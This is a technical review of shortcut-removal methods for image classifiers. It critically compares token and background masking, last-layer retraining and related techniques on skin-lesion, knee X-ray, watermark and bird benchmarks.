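A person can make the choice instead. LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, writes a short caption for each prototype patch, and a second language model turns the captions into one sentence naming a possible shortcut. For the knee X-rays, one sentence named the letters L and R appearing with the number 14. The same prompt also produced a supposed shortcut, such as bones or body parts, for the cluster that had none, because the prompt is written to get one every time. So a person still has to judge whether the named feature is relevant to the diagnosis.

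In a user study, 34 people read a description of each dataset and three such sentences, without seeing any images, and picked the sentence most likely to describe a shortcut. They were right 86.8% of the time, against a chance level of 51.3%, which was this high because often more than one answer was correct. The printed test statistic, $t = 1670.8$, must be a mistake. The reported mean, standard deviation and sample size give about 11.8, which still means that accuracy was far above chance.

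All the sentences described the cluster that the automatic score had already chosen, and the experimenters had checked that a correct answer was among them. The study is good evidence that the descriptions are understandable, but it doesn't test whether people would have chosen the same cluster. The accuracy figures below come from the automatic score alone.

### Deleting the patches from a new image

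At test time, a nearest-neighbour classifier examines each patch. Its reference set contains the keys $K_s$ of high-scoring patches from the shortcut cluster and an equal number of keys $K_n$ from low-scoring patches in the other cluster. For a new patch with key $k_t$,

$$\text{ablate}(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{KNN}_{\{K_s, K_n\}}(k_t) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so the software drops a patch when most of its nearest neighbours in the reference set are shortcut patches.

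These keys come from the last block, so the transformer must process the complete image once to identify which patches to drop. It then processes the remaining tokens in a second pass. By the last block, attention has mixed information across the image many times, so a patch next to a bandage may have a bandage-like key. The dropped patches are removed before the first block, however, so their content can't reach any other token in the second pass. The bandage can still affect the prediction only through patches that the nearest-neighbour test missed.

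Retraining the last layer on the masked images is optional. "The last transformer layer" in the paper could mean a whole block with about 7 million parameters, but it probably means the linear head, since the paper describes the step as analogous to Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR).

The procedure takes little compute. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, masking took 89 seconds for the skin data, and masking with retraining took 121. Just Train Twice, which trains a second full model, took 2,886 seconds.

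### Three benchmarks, partly man-made

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on two medical datasets and a pair of ImageNet classes.

| | Skin lesions | Knee X-rays | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Benign or malignant | No or moderate osteoarthritis | Storage chest or carton |
| Shortcut | Coloured bandage | Marker in a corner | Chinese characters |
| Training images | 2,000 per class | 1,000 per class | About 300 per class |
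| Of these, with shortcut | 1,000 benign, 10 malignant | 500 healthy, 25 arthritic | Cartons only |
| Misled group | Malignant with bandage | Arthritic with marker | Chest with watermark |

Most of the bandages in the skin data are real, but those on malignant lesions were added by editing, in ten training images and 100 test images. According to the *Supplementary Material*, the experimenters cut bandages out of unused training images and pasted them onto the lesions, varying the bandages' size, colour and position.

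The knee markers are all artificial. They are the letters L and R, cut from an X-ray of a hand and pasted into a random corner with a slight tilt, though the main text describes them as hospital tags. For each class, the test set has 100 images with a marker and 100 without.

The watermark experiment builds on a finding by Li and colleagues that many ImageNet images of cartons carry Chinese text. Training uses these real watermarks. For testing, software adds a watermark to unmarked photographs of both classes, so each test photograph exists with and without a watermark.

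The knee benchmark is thus easier in one respect, because its markers come from the same cutouts in every split. The prototypes therefore closely match the markers the nearest-neighbour test must find. With the other two datasets, the method learns mostly from real bandages and watermarks and must then recognise pasted or software-drawn ones.

Kuhn and colleagues left Waterbirds out of their tests because they considered vision transformers robust to it, with more than 90% accuracy on the worst group. Le and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Kuhn paper, measured only 65% with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet, so there was room for improvement. The method remains untested on a shortcut that fills most of the picture. It did not work on CelebA, where removing one shortcut exposed others.

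### What masking achieved

The next table gives accuracy on the misled group, with standard deviations over three random seeds. The last two rows show how often the method dropped at least one token.

| | Skin lesions | Knee X-rays | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 51.7 ± 3.7% | 37.3 ± 4.8% | 69.0 ± 4.2% |
| Masking only | 61.0 ± 2.4% | 80.0 ± 8.6% | 75.0 ± 2.4% |
| Masking and retraining | 74.7 ± 7.0% | 81.7 ± 6.3% | 87.0 ± 6.5% |
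| Share of full gain from masking alone | 40% | 96% | 33% |
| Images with the shortcut that lost a token | 89.6% | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| Images without it that lost a token | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.5% |

The shares are rough estimates because they come from only three seeds. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard errors are about 11 points for the skin lesions and 14 for each of the others. The knee result is clearly different from the rest, but the data can't show whether masking contributed a larger share on skin lesions or on watermarks. The 6-point watermark gain is only about twice its standard error. The misled group has about 100 test images in each case, so a single image changes the result by about one point.

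The knee result also needs a correction. The paper fixes the "worst group" in advance as arthritic knees with a marker, but a different group has the lowest accuracy after masking. Average accuracy over the four equal groups rose by 4.2 points, from 76.5% to 80.7%, which is a total of about 17 points across the groups. Arthritic knees with a marker gained 43 points, and the two groups without a marker can't have changed because masking didn't alter their images. Healthy knees with a marker must therefore have lost about 26 points, which leaves them at 74% or lower.

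So the lowest group accuracy after masking is at most 74%, not the headline 80%. The gain is still large, but the headline figure doesn't reflect the drop in cue-aligned accuracy. Some loss among healthy knees was predictable, because the classifier had been using the marker to get them right.

### Why masking alone fell short on skin lesions and watermarks

At least for the watermarks, the average accuracies are evidence against one explanation, that the head was still tuned to the shortcut and had to be refitted. Without masking, the four groups average 91.2%. If the misled group is at 69.0%, the other three must average 98.6%, and each must be at least 95.8%, including the group with the same storage chests but no watermark.

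The original classifier, head included, therefore labels at least 96% of these photographs correctly when the watermark is truly absent. It manages 75% when the method has masked the watermark. Perfect removal would have been worth about 27 points without any retraining, and the method obtained 6. The same arithmetic puts malignant lesions without a bandage at 93% or higher, assuming that the skin average also weights the groups equally. (Those may not be the same lesions as the ones with pasted bandages, so the comparison is looser.)

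Other work also shows that an unchanged head can still work once the cue is gone. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) removes the shortcut from the features instead of the image. The method trains a small network to re-express a classifier's last-layer features as a larger set of sparsely active ones, switches off the 1% that correlate most with the bandage, and converts the result back for the original head. For a ResNet-50 on skin lesions, accuracy on malignant images with bandages rose from 33.5% to 74.9%. AlexNet, an older network, improved much less, from 38.6% to 52.8%.

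A head tuned to the watermark does damage only if something still activates it. The likely cause is the mask, which could fail in several ways.

The method removed no tokens from about 10% of the skin images with a bandage and 14% of the watermarked photographs. If the missed skin images were as hard as the rest, accuracy on them stayed at 51.7% and accuracy on the treated ones was about 62%. Catching every image would then have added about a point. The detection rate pools benign and malignant images, but even if all the misses were malignant, accuracy on the treated images would be only 63%. The gain for watermarks would be similarly small. Missed images could explain the shortfall only if they were heavily concentrated among the classifier's errors.

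The masking could also remove only part of the shortcut, which seems the best explanation for the shortfall. An image counts as detected when it loses a single token, but a bandage or a line of text can extend over many patches, and those at the edge show a mixture of cue and object. A knee marker is a single letter and should fit into a few patches. According to the *Supplementary Material*, all 200 skin prototypes inspected by hand contained a bandage. This confirms that the prototypes are the right kind of patch, but not that the test finds every such patch in a new image. The experimenters had no annotations of where the shortcuts were, but they could have recorded the positions when they pasted the bandages and watermarks into the misled groups. Masking those positions would show how much of the shortfall comes from incomplete removal.

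The mask could also delete useful content. This is less likely for the knee marker, which sits in a corner well away from the joint, than for a bandage, which lies on the skin near the lesion. One of the generated descriptions places the Chinese characters "on the boxes", so deleting them also deletes part of the box. This probably does little harm. When Kang and colleagues removed the 20 most influential tokens from ImageNet photographs, a supervised ViT-B/16's confidence in the correct label fell by only 0.20 on average. But chests and cartons look alike, so losing a hinge or lid might matter more for them than for the objects in most ImageNet photographs.

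### The missing control

Retraining added 14 points on skin lesions and 12 on watermarks. Incomplete masking could still be the main problem, because a head refitted on imperfectly masked images could learn to give less weight to the spurious patches that remain. But the head could also have improved for reasons unrelated to masking, such as fitting the held-out images better.

The obvious control is to refit the last layer on the same images without masking them or using group labels. Kuhn and colleagues don't report it. The nearest comparison is ordinary DFR, which uses unmasked images but balances them by group.

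| | Skin lesions | Knee X-rays | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 51.7% | 37.3% | 69.0% |
| DFR on full images | 59.3% | 41.7% | 80.3% |
| Masking only | 61.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Masking and retraining | 74.7% | 81.7% | 87.0% |

For watermarks, DFR without masking gained 11 points and masking without retraining gained 6. The combined method gained 18, close to the sum of the two, as one would expect if each contributed its own improvement. On the skin lesions, the combined method gained 23 points, compared with a sum of 17 for the separate gains, but DFR and the combined method each had a standard deviation of about 7. On the knees, retraining hardly mattered with or without the mask.

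DFR may also have been at a disadvantage because it needs examples of every group, and the skin validation set has only about one malignant image with a bandage. When Ahsan and colleagues applied DFR to a ResNet-50 on skin lesions, its score fell from 33.5% to 20.6% with 25 images per group but rose to 73.0% with 200. Le and colleagues used DFR to raise a ViT-B/16 from 16% to 76% on a larger skin collection, again without masking.

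The results therefore don't establish that retraining has to use masked images, and we can't treat the extra 12 to 14 points as a measure of how much spurious information the head stores. The retrained classifier also wasn't tested on full images. That test would help, since a head that had stopped using the bandage should do well even with the bandage in view.

### Finding the cue in a single image

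Clustering can only find a cue that recurs across many images. The one-token deletions of Kang and colleagues work on a single image. The influence of token $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's confidence in the correct label for the full image and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ is its confidence without token $k$. They then compare the influence of tokens inside and outside a hand-drawn box around the object. Their Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) is

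$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in B_{\text{out}}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k \in B_{\text{in}}} \Delta_k}.$$

A value of 2 means the most influential patch outside the box contributes twice as much as the most influential one inside it. A companion index, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maxima. It is less sensitive to a small cue such as a watermark, because many uninformative patches dilute the average.

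On ImageNet photographs that all three test models classified correctly, a supervised ViT-B/16 averaged 0.64 on M-TSI. The same architecture trained without labels using DINO averaged 0.35, so the training procedure affects how much a model relies on the surroundings. In several high-scoring photographs, the model relied on a watermark. The supervised model also averaged above 3 on space bars, ice-hockey pucks and ping-pong balls. These objects may fill only a single patch, so it is sensible to use the rest of the scene to recognise them. A high score therefore indicates reliance on context, which isn't always a shortcut.

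Kang and colleagues had no ground truth for which cues were spurious, so they checked M-TSI by adding noise to the core or non-core regions of 4,375 images and comparing the resulting drops in confidence. The two methods agreed on whether the surroundings mattered more than the object in 62.9% of images for the supervised model and 77.3% for DINO. That is only moderate agreement, but the noise test is also imperfect, because noise can disturb the network as well as hide content.

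The index needs a box and the correct label for every image, so it can't guide masking on new, unlabelled photographs, and the method doesn't repair the model. The index can also miss shortcuts in the images that matter most here. When a malignant lesion is photographed with a bandage, removing the bandage raises the model's confidence in the correct label, so the bandage's $\Delta_k$ is negative and a maximum over all outside tokens will usually miss it. Measuring confidence in the predicted label instead would make the bandage's influence positive.

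Even then, removing one token at a time can underestimate a large cue. If a bandage covers ten patches and any few of them are enough to identify it, deleting one barely changes the output, so each patch looks harmless. The nearest-neighbour test of Kuhn and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares patches with known shortcut patches and removes all the matches together.

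## How much more is gained by retraining on masked images?

In the most complete test of this question, masking the background at test time raised accuracy on birds in swapped surroundings by 3 to 11 percentage points, and fitting a new linear head on masked images added another 3 to 12. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023) reports these figures for six pretrained networks, each tested with all four combinations of full and masked images in training and testing. The comparison includes a head fitted in the same way on the same images without masks, a control missing from Kuhn and colleagues' later experiment.

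### Six networks, four combinations

The task is to identify a bird's species from 200 options. The heads are trained on 5,994 photographs from CUB, the collection from which Waterbirds takes its birds. These photographs have no artificially added shortcut, so any link between species and background comes from the birds' natural habitats. One test set contains ordinary CUB photographs, and the other contains Waterbirds composites, which show CUB birds against different scenes. All figures are 200-way accuracies over a whole test set, not worst-group accuracies, and guessing would score 0.5%, so they aren't comparable with two-label Waterbirds scores.

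A segmentation network trained on CUB's bird outlines finds the bird, and the software sets every other pixel to zero. The masked images then go to six other networks. Three are ConvNeXts, a modern convolutional design, pretrained on ImageNet, and three are vision transformers pretrained without labels using DINOv2. The transformers receive the blank patches too, because the method doesn't drop tokens. Aniraj and colleagues kept the weights of all six networks fixed, so "retraining" here means fitting a new linear layer for 90 epochs.

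The first word of each column heading below describes the images used to fit the head, and the second describes the test images. The first table gives accuracy (%) on swapped backgrounds.

| Network | Full, full | Full, masked | Masked, full | Masked, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 55.82 | 67.12 | 64.21 | 77.33 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 65.96 | 68.51 | 67.21 | 80.10 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 66.83 | 70.69 | 73.67 | 82.81 |
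| ViT-S | 71.15 | 77.59 | 78.61 | 84.05 |
| ViT-B | 76.65 | 83.00 | 82.15 | 86.93 |
| ViT-L | 80.76 | 85.61 | 84.67 | 88.30 |

The second gives accuracy (%) on ordinary bird photographs.

| Network | Full, full | Full, masked | Masked, full | Masked, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 86.56 | 78.60 | 83.84 | 84.43 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.00 | 77.52 | 84.36 | 85.69 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 88.05 | 78.68 | 87.22 | 87.38 |
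| ViT-S | 88.26 | 82.27 | 85.89 | 87.92 |
| ViT-B | 89.20 | 87.69 | 88.35 | 90.10 |
| ViT-L | 89.79 | 88.91 | 88.35 | 91.06 |

On swapped backgrounds, retraining adds 10 to 12 points beyond masking alone for the convolutional networks and 3 to 6 for the transformers. Masking alone accounts for 2.6 of ConvNeXt-B's total gain of 14.1 points, but 6.4 of ViT-B's 10.3.

The ordinary photographs help explain the difference. Their backgrounds are mostly helpful or harmless, and masking them at test time costs ConvNeXt-B 10.5 points and ViT-B only 1.5. A new head recovers 8.2 of ConvNeXt-B's lost points, so most of the loss can't be due to missing information. The features of the masked image still identified the species, but the old head misclassified them. With a new head, ViT-B does slightly better on masked photographs than it did on full ones.

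The two families differ in pretraining and resolution as well as architecture, so this result can't be credited to the transformer architecture alone. Inputs are 224 pixels wide for the ConvNeXts and 518 for the transformers.

Mask quality limits both the old heads and the new ones. The two test sets show the same birds, so with perfect masks they would be almost identical. Yet after retraining, ConvNeXt-B scores 85.7% on masked photographs and 80.1% on masked composites, and ViT-B scores 90.1% and 86.9%. The segmentation network is less accurate on composites, where its overlap with the true bird outline is 91.8%, compared with 96.1% on photographs (100% is a perfect match). Leftover scenery and missing parts of the birds probably account for much of the remaining gap, though traces of cutting and pasting may contribute.

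### What a new head can repair

A classifier with only two features shows when retraining should matter. Let $c$ be the core feature, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and $s$ the shortcut, +1 for water and −1 for land. The head computes

$$z = w_c c + w_s s + b$$

and answers "waterbird" when $z$ is positive. Suppose that training on skewed data produced $w_c = 1$, $w_s = 1.5$ and $b = 0$. A waterbird on land then scores $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, which is wrong.

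If the masked region maps to a neutral value, $s = 0$, the shortcut term vanishes. Waterbirds then score 1 and landbirds −1 from the core feature alone, so the old head classifies every masked image correctly despite its large weight on the shortcut, and retraining can't improve its accuracy.

Now suppose the network responds to a blank background somewhat as it does to a dark forest, with $s = -0.8$. The old weight turns this into a constant error of $1.5 \times (-0.8) = -1.2$ on every masked image. Landbirds score −2.2 and are still classified correctly, but waterbirds score −0.2 and are misclassified. This includes waterbirds photographed against water, which scored 2.5 before masking. ConvNeXt-B shows this kind of loss on ordinary photographs. Refitting the head removes the loss, and can do so in more than one way.

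| Image | Old head | Same weights, $b = 1.2$ | $w_s = 0$, $b = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, masked ($s = -0.8$) | −0.2 (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Landbird, masked ($s = -0.8$) | −2.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Waterbird on land, full image | −0.5 (wrong) | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Landbird on water, full image | 0.5 (wrong) | 1.7 (wrong) | −1.0 |

Both new heads are perfect on masked images, but the first still has its full weight on the shortcut. Since $s$ never varies in the masked training images, changing $w_s$ shifts the head's output by the same amount on all of them, just as changing $b$ does. A head that starts from small weights and is trained with a penalty on large ones should end up near the last column, while one that starts from the old weights may end up near the middle column. High accuracy on masked images therefore doesn't prove that retraining has removed the shortcut from the head, so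 the test on full images is useful.

Results from MCal, a correction for missingness bias, suggest that real networks behave somewhat like this example. Sridhar and colleagues adjust only the final class scores, using six fitted numbers for a two-class model, and this raised accuracy on brain scans at every masked fraction they tried. A separate correction for each fraction worked better, because the bias depends on how much of the image is missing. The error is therefore not quite constant. Since birds fill very different shares of their photographs, a single new head can correct the typical error but not how the error varies between images.

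### Heads that never saw a background

The heads in the "masked, full" column could not learn from CUB which backgrounds go with which species. On swapped backgrounds, they beat the ordinary heads on all six networks, by 1.3 to 8.4 points. Both kinds of head were tested on the same images and used the same network features, so some of the reliance on backgrounds must have been in the ordinary heads' weights.

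Much of the background's effect remains after the head is retrained on masked images, at least in the convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-B gains only 1.3 points from the new head on full composites, then another 12.9 when the test images are masked too. The background affects the prediction through features that the head uses to identify the bird.

These ConvNeXt heads, fitted on blank backgrounds, lose only 0.2 to 1.3 points on ordinary photographs with natural backgrounds, compared with 9 to 13 when the backgrounds are swapped. A likely reason is that some pretrained features respond to both seabirds and the sea, so natural scenery pushes the score toward the correct class, while swapped scenery often pushes it away. In the transformers the two losses are closer, at about 2 to 3 points with natural backgrounds and 4 to 5 with swapped ones.

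However, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found that some backgrounds in the Waterbirds composites already contain a bird, occasionally one with the opposite label. A second bird would mislead any head, and masking would remove it.

A newer result is less favourable to testing on full images. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) tested a model that learns to mask irrelevant regions, using *ImageNet* photographs with swapped backgrounds. On unmasked images, the model's accuracy fell about as much as the baseline's between ordinary and swapped backgrounds, and it was more robust only with the mask applied. In the bird experiment, masked training did reduce this drop, from 22 to 17 points for ConvNeXt-B and from 13 to 6 for ViT-B. Masked training can therefore make a classifier more robust on full images, but the benefit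 is much less dependable than when the test images are masked as well.

### Updating the whole network

Aniraj and colleagues also fine-tuned every layer of the two mid-sized networks. The figures are again 200-way accuracy (%) on swapped backgrounds, with the same kind of image in training and testing.

| Network and images | New head only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, full | 65.96 | 76.20 |
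| ConvNeXt-B, masked | 80.10 | 87.01 |
| ViT-B, full | 76.65 | 68.36 |
| ViT-B, masked | 86.93 | 88.81 |

On masked images, full fine-tuning adds 7 points for ConvNeXt-B and 2 for ViT-B, which nearly closes the gap between them. On full images, it makes ViT-B 8 points worse. Accuracy on ordinary photographs only went from 89.2% to 89.4%, so the usual test would not have revealed this drop. Full fine-tuning also ran for 300 epochs instead of 90 and used stronger augmentation, so the number of trainable weights isn't the only difference between the columns.

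The benefit of masking also depends on which features the head receives. The transformer results above use the class token together with the average of the patch tokens. With the backbone fixed, masking raised accuracy from 24.7% to 66.4% when the head received only the patch average, and from 80.4% to 86.8% when it received only the class token. The class token evidently carries less of the background, or at least carries it in a form that a linear head can ignore more easily. After fine-tuning on masked images, the patch average became the best choice, with 89.2% accuracy.

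Later work by the same group does not need bird outlines. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) presents iFAM, a model made of two transformers trained together. The first processes the full image and sorts its patches into a few object parts and a background. It is trained to do this using only class labels and some assumptions about the shape of parts. The second makes the prediction, with an attention mask that restricts it to the object patches.

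On the same 200-way test, iFAM reached 86.1% to 86.2%, compared with 88.8% for the 2023 approach with supervised masks. Freezing the second transformer's weights lowered iFAM's score from 86.1% to 83.7% on this test, and its worst-group accuracy from 88.6% to 85.0% on MetaShift's cats and dogs. These losses are consistent with the earlier finding for ViT-B that training more than the head adds a few points once the background is removed.

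A network trained this way can also benefit from further masking without retraining. When Aniraj and colleagues set iFAM to divide MetaShift images into eight parts instead of four, one part consistently covered indoor furnishings, which are associated with cats in the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 78.8%. Dropping that part from every test image raised it to 81.7%, and also dropping patches that fitted their assigned part poorly raised it to 83.0%. This masking is useful, but choosing four parts in the first place would have helped more.

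### Changing the training images so that test images need no mask

Several methods edit only the training images and deploy the classifier on full images, so they do not need to find the object in every new image.

MaskTune doesn't require outlines or knowledge of the shortcut. It starts with a normally trained network and computes a heat map for each training image, showing which regions contributed most to the network's prediction. It then blanks every location whose value is more than two standard deviations above the map's mean, and trains the network for one more epoch on the masked images at a low learning rate. The network can then lower its loss only by using other parts of the image, because the strongest evidence is hidden.

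MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 78.0%, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used no group labels, even for tuning, and the best competing method under that restriction reached 55.0%. For Waterbirds, they first removed composites with a second bird and corrected mislabelled species. On this cleaned version, worst-group accuracy was 80.8% for an ordinary network, 86.4% for MaskTune and 89.3% for GroupDRO. The ordinary network's score is about 20 points above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported on the original dataset, so errors in the benchmark may account for more of the original failure than MaskTune fixed.

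MaskTune hides whatever the network relied on most, which may be the bird's bill instead of the water. Its theoretical argument shows only that, if training always finds the simplest model that fits the data, a model that still fits after masking must be at least as complex as the first. Any added complexity could come from a second shortcut. The method is also sensitive to the training schedule, and longer training or a higher learning rate made the network forget useful features. Masking also can't remove a faint shift in every pixel, such as a particular camera might cause, because the shift isn't confined to one region.

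An edit to the training images can itself become a shortcut, just as the outline of a mask can. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) studied a network that detects tennis rackets in everyday photographs. The network was right on 86.6% of racket images with a person in them and 41.2% of those without. Hiding the people changed its answer in 63% of images that had both a person and a racket. If these edited images, with grey boxes over the people, were added to the training set to correct this, every image with a grey box would contain a racket, so the network could learn to rely on the box instead.

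Their method, SPIRE, balances both the objects and the edits. For example, 200 training images might include 90 with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person and 90 with neither. From the first 90, SPIRE makes 40 copies without the person and 40 without the racket. From the last 90, it makes 40 copies with an added racket and 40 with an added person. Each of the four groups then has 90 images, so a person no longer predicts a racket. Half of the images with something removed contain a racket, and so do half of those with something added, so neither kind of edit predicts the label.

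The gains from retraining varied widely. Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks images that contain the target above those that don't, on data where the shortcut doesn't help. When the task was to tell runways from streets and the shortcut was airplanes, average precision rose from 48.9% to 83.2%. On the full collection of everyday photographs, where they refit only the last layer to correct 29 shortcuts at once, it rose from 46.2% to 47.3%. The accuracy gap between target images with and without the shortcut object shrank by only 14%, so the model still relied on the shortcuts almost as much as before.

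In the runway task, no edit can turn a runway into a street, so SPIRE could not balance the grey boxes. They ended up as closely correlated with runways as the airplanes had been. This did no visible harm because the test photographs contained no boxes. If someone also masked airplanes at test time, the classifier could use the resulting boxes as a cue for runways.

Background swapping leaves no blank region. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), a small network learns to separate birds from scenery, a generative model fills the holes the birds leave, and the software pastes each bird onto randomly chosen backgrounds throughout training. For Waterbirds, the separating network needed 287 images with the bird marked on a 16 by 16 grid. One person did the marking in a little over four hours.

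The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50, with the usual training set and with one that contains no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

| Method | Usual training set | No counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% |

The right-hand column is the strongest evidence for the method. The method creates the combinations missing from the training set, so their absence hardly matters. A vision transformer gave similar results, at 90.8% and 89.8%.

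Filling the gaps with the average background colour or scrambled pixels instead of using the generative model lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Errors in the separation mattered more. Accuracy fell sharply when too little of the picture was marked as bird, which leaves the pasted birds incomplete and may leave pieces of bird in the scenery. Marking too much as bird did little harm.

Roder and Schweighofer mention classifying masked test images as an alternative but don't test it, so it remains unclear whether swapping in training beats masking in both training and testing. They also tuned their own method and its competitors partly on worst-group accuracy in a validation set, so choosing the settings required some counterexamples, even for the right-hand column.

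### What refitting the last layer on full images leaves behind

DFR's fall from 90.7% to 15.1% shows how much last-layer retraining depends on the images used for it. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the held-out images seem as skewed as the training set. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1 in both sets, kept the amount of data constant, and gave the ordinary baseline the held-out images too. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

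This bears on the gains that Kuhn and colleagues got from refitting on masked skin images. Their validation set was about as skewed as their training set, so fitting a new head on the full images should have helped little. That makes it more likely that the masks produced the gains, though Hill and colleagues tested other networks and no medical images.

Masking and group balancing both break the link between the shortcut and the label. Balancing leaves the shortcut in the images but provides enough counterexamples that it no longer predicts the label. Masking stops the shortcut from varying across images, so retraining the head requires neither counterexamples nor group labels.

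Training a new head on balanced groups may not stop the model from using the shortcut. Le and colleagues pasted coloured patches onto malignant images to create the missing group, then applied DFR to a ResNet-50 trained on their skin-lesion collection.

| Group | Ordinary training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
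| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy improved greatly on both malignant groups. But a classifier that ignored the patches should be about equally accurate with and without them. After DFR, accuracy is 18 points higher with a patch than without one on benign lesions, and 13 points higher on malignant lesions, where patches made almost no difference before DFR. The new head may have learned to distinguish real patches, which appear only on benign lesions, from pasted ones, which appear only on malignant lesions. If so, the balanced set replaced one shortcut with another.

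Le and colleagues looked for the remaining reliance in individual neurons of the layer that feeds the head. On the skin data, DFR had set 96% of the head's weights to zero, which switched off some neurons that responded mainly to patches. Of the neurons it kept, some responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present. A new head can't separate the two responses of such a neuron, but removing the patch from the image would leave the neuron only the lesion to respond to. The evidence for these mixed neurons is a few activation maps, and Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

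## Why does masking the image work better than masking the model's features?

Masking the image removes the background before the network processes it. If the mask is applied to the network's final features instead, some background information remains, because the features at the bird's location already contain information about the scenery. When Aniraj and colleagues fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-B, it identified 87.0% of birds in swapped surroundings with masked images and 78.4% with masked features. With a frozen vision transformer, masking the features made no difference.

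### Early and late masking as formulas

Let $x$ be the image and $m$ a mask with ones on the bird and zeros elsewhere. The backbone $h$ turns an image into a grid of features, and $g$ pools that grid and applies the linear head. Early masking computes

$$y = g(h(x \odot m)),$$

and late masking computes

$$y = g(h(x) \odot m'),$$

where $m'$ is the same mask shrunk to the size of the feature grid.

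If the mask stays the same, replacing the forest behind a gull with open sea doesn't change $x \odot m$, so the early-masked prediction can't change either. In the second formula, $h$ processes the whole image, so the replacement can alter every entry of $h(x)$, including those that $m'$ keeps.

As a toy example, suppose that in each of a transformer's 12 blocks, a bird token keeps 90% of its content and takes the other 10% from background tokens that never change. After the last block, $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%, of its content is original and 72% comes from the background. Late masking keeps the whole token, including the background content. Real blocks add to a token instead of overwriting it, and training affects what they mix, so the true share could be very different.

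Convolutional networks mix information more locally, but the ConvNeXts in these experiments have 36 blocks with filters 7 cells wide. By the last stage, a 224-pixel image has shrunk to a 7 by 7 grid, so a filter at the centre covers the whole image.

### Masking at three depths

Aniraj and colleagues fine-tuned three ConvNeXts with the mask at one of three points. The table gives accuracy (%) on swapped backgrounds.

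| Network | After the last stage | After the second-to-last stage | On the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 77.19 | 81.22 | 87.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.42 | 80.04 | 87.01 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 79.39 | 79.68 | 88.19 |

Earlier masking was better in every network. Moving the mask back one stage added only 4.0, 1.6 and 0.3 points, while moving it from there to the image added another 7 to 9. The mask in the middle column is still applied very late, after 33 of the 36 blocks.

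The masks' low resolution may explain part of the pattern, but it is unlikely to be the main problem. Each cell of the final grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, and each cell of the grid before it covers 16 by 16, so a late mask follows the bird's outline only roughly. But ConvNeXt-L gained almost nothing from the finer grid. Aniraj and colleagues found no stable training settings for an intermediate mask in a transformer, so only the earliest and latest masks can be compared there.

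### Why late masking doesn't help the frozen transformer

The next table adds late masking to the earlier comparison of new heads and full fine-tuning, again with accuracy (%) on swapped backgrounds.

| Mask | ConvNeXt-B, new head only | ConvNeXt-B, whole network | ViT-B, new head only | ViT-B, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.96 | 76.20 | 76.65 | 68.36 |
| Late | 77.95 | 78.42 | 76.55 | 74.76 |
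| Early | 80.10 | 87.01 | 86.93 | 88.81 |

(The paper prints the frozen transformer's score without a mask as 76.55 in one place and 76.65 in two others.)

With a frozen ConvNeXt, early masking gains 14.1 points and late masking gains 12.0. With the frozen transformer, early masking gains 10.3 points and late masking gains none. Aniraj and colleagues attribute the ConvNeXt's result to its architecture, which keeps features close to the image region they describe. That may be part of the explanation, but their comparison of different inputs to the transformer's head suggests that the class token matters more.

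| Input to the ViT-B head | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, class token | 80.35 | 75.10 | 86.81 |
| Frozen, patch average | 24.71 | 71.63 | 66.37 |
| Frozen, both | 76.65 | 76.55 | 86.93 |
| Fine-tuned, class token | 71.35 | 80.54 | 88.60 |
| Fine-tuned, patch average | 67.74 | 84.50 | 89.22 |
| Fine-tuned, both | 68.36 | 74.76 | 88.81 |

When the head receives only the average of the frozen patch tokens, late masking adds 47 points and beats early masking. Early masking is at a disadvantage here because the blacked-out patches stay in the sequence and their tokens dilute the average, whereas late masking sets those tokens to zero. Much of late masking's gain probably comes from removing this dilution, since it also raises accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the scenery rarely misleads, from 62.2% to 84.2%.

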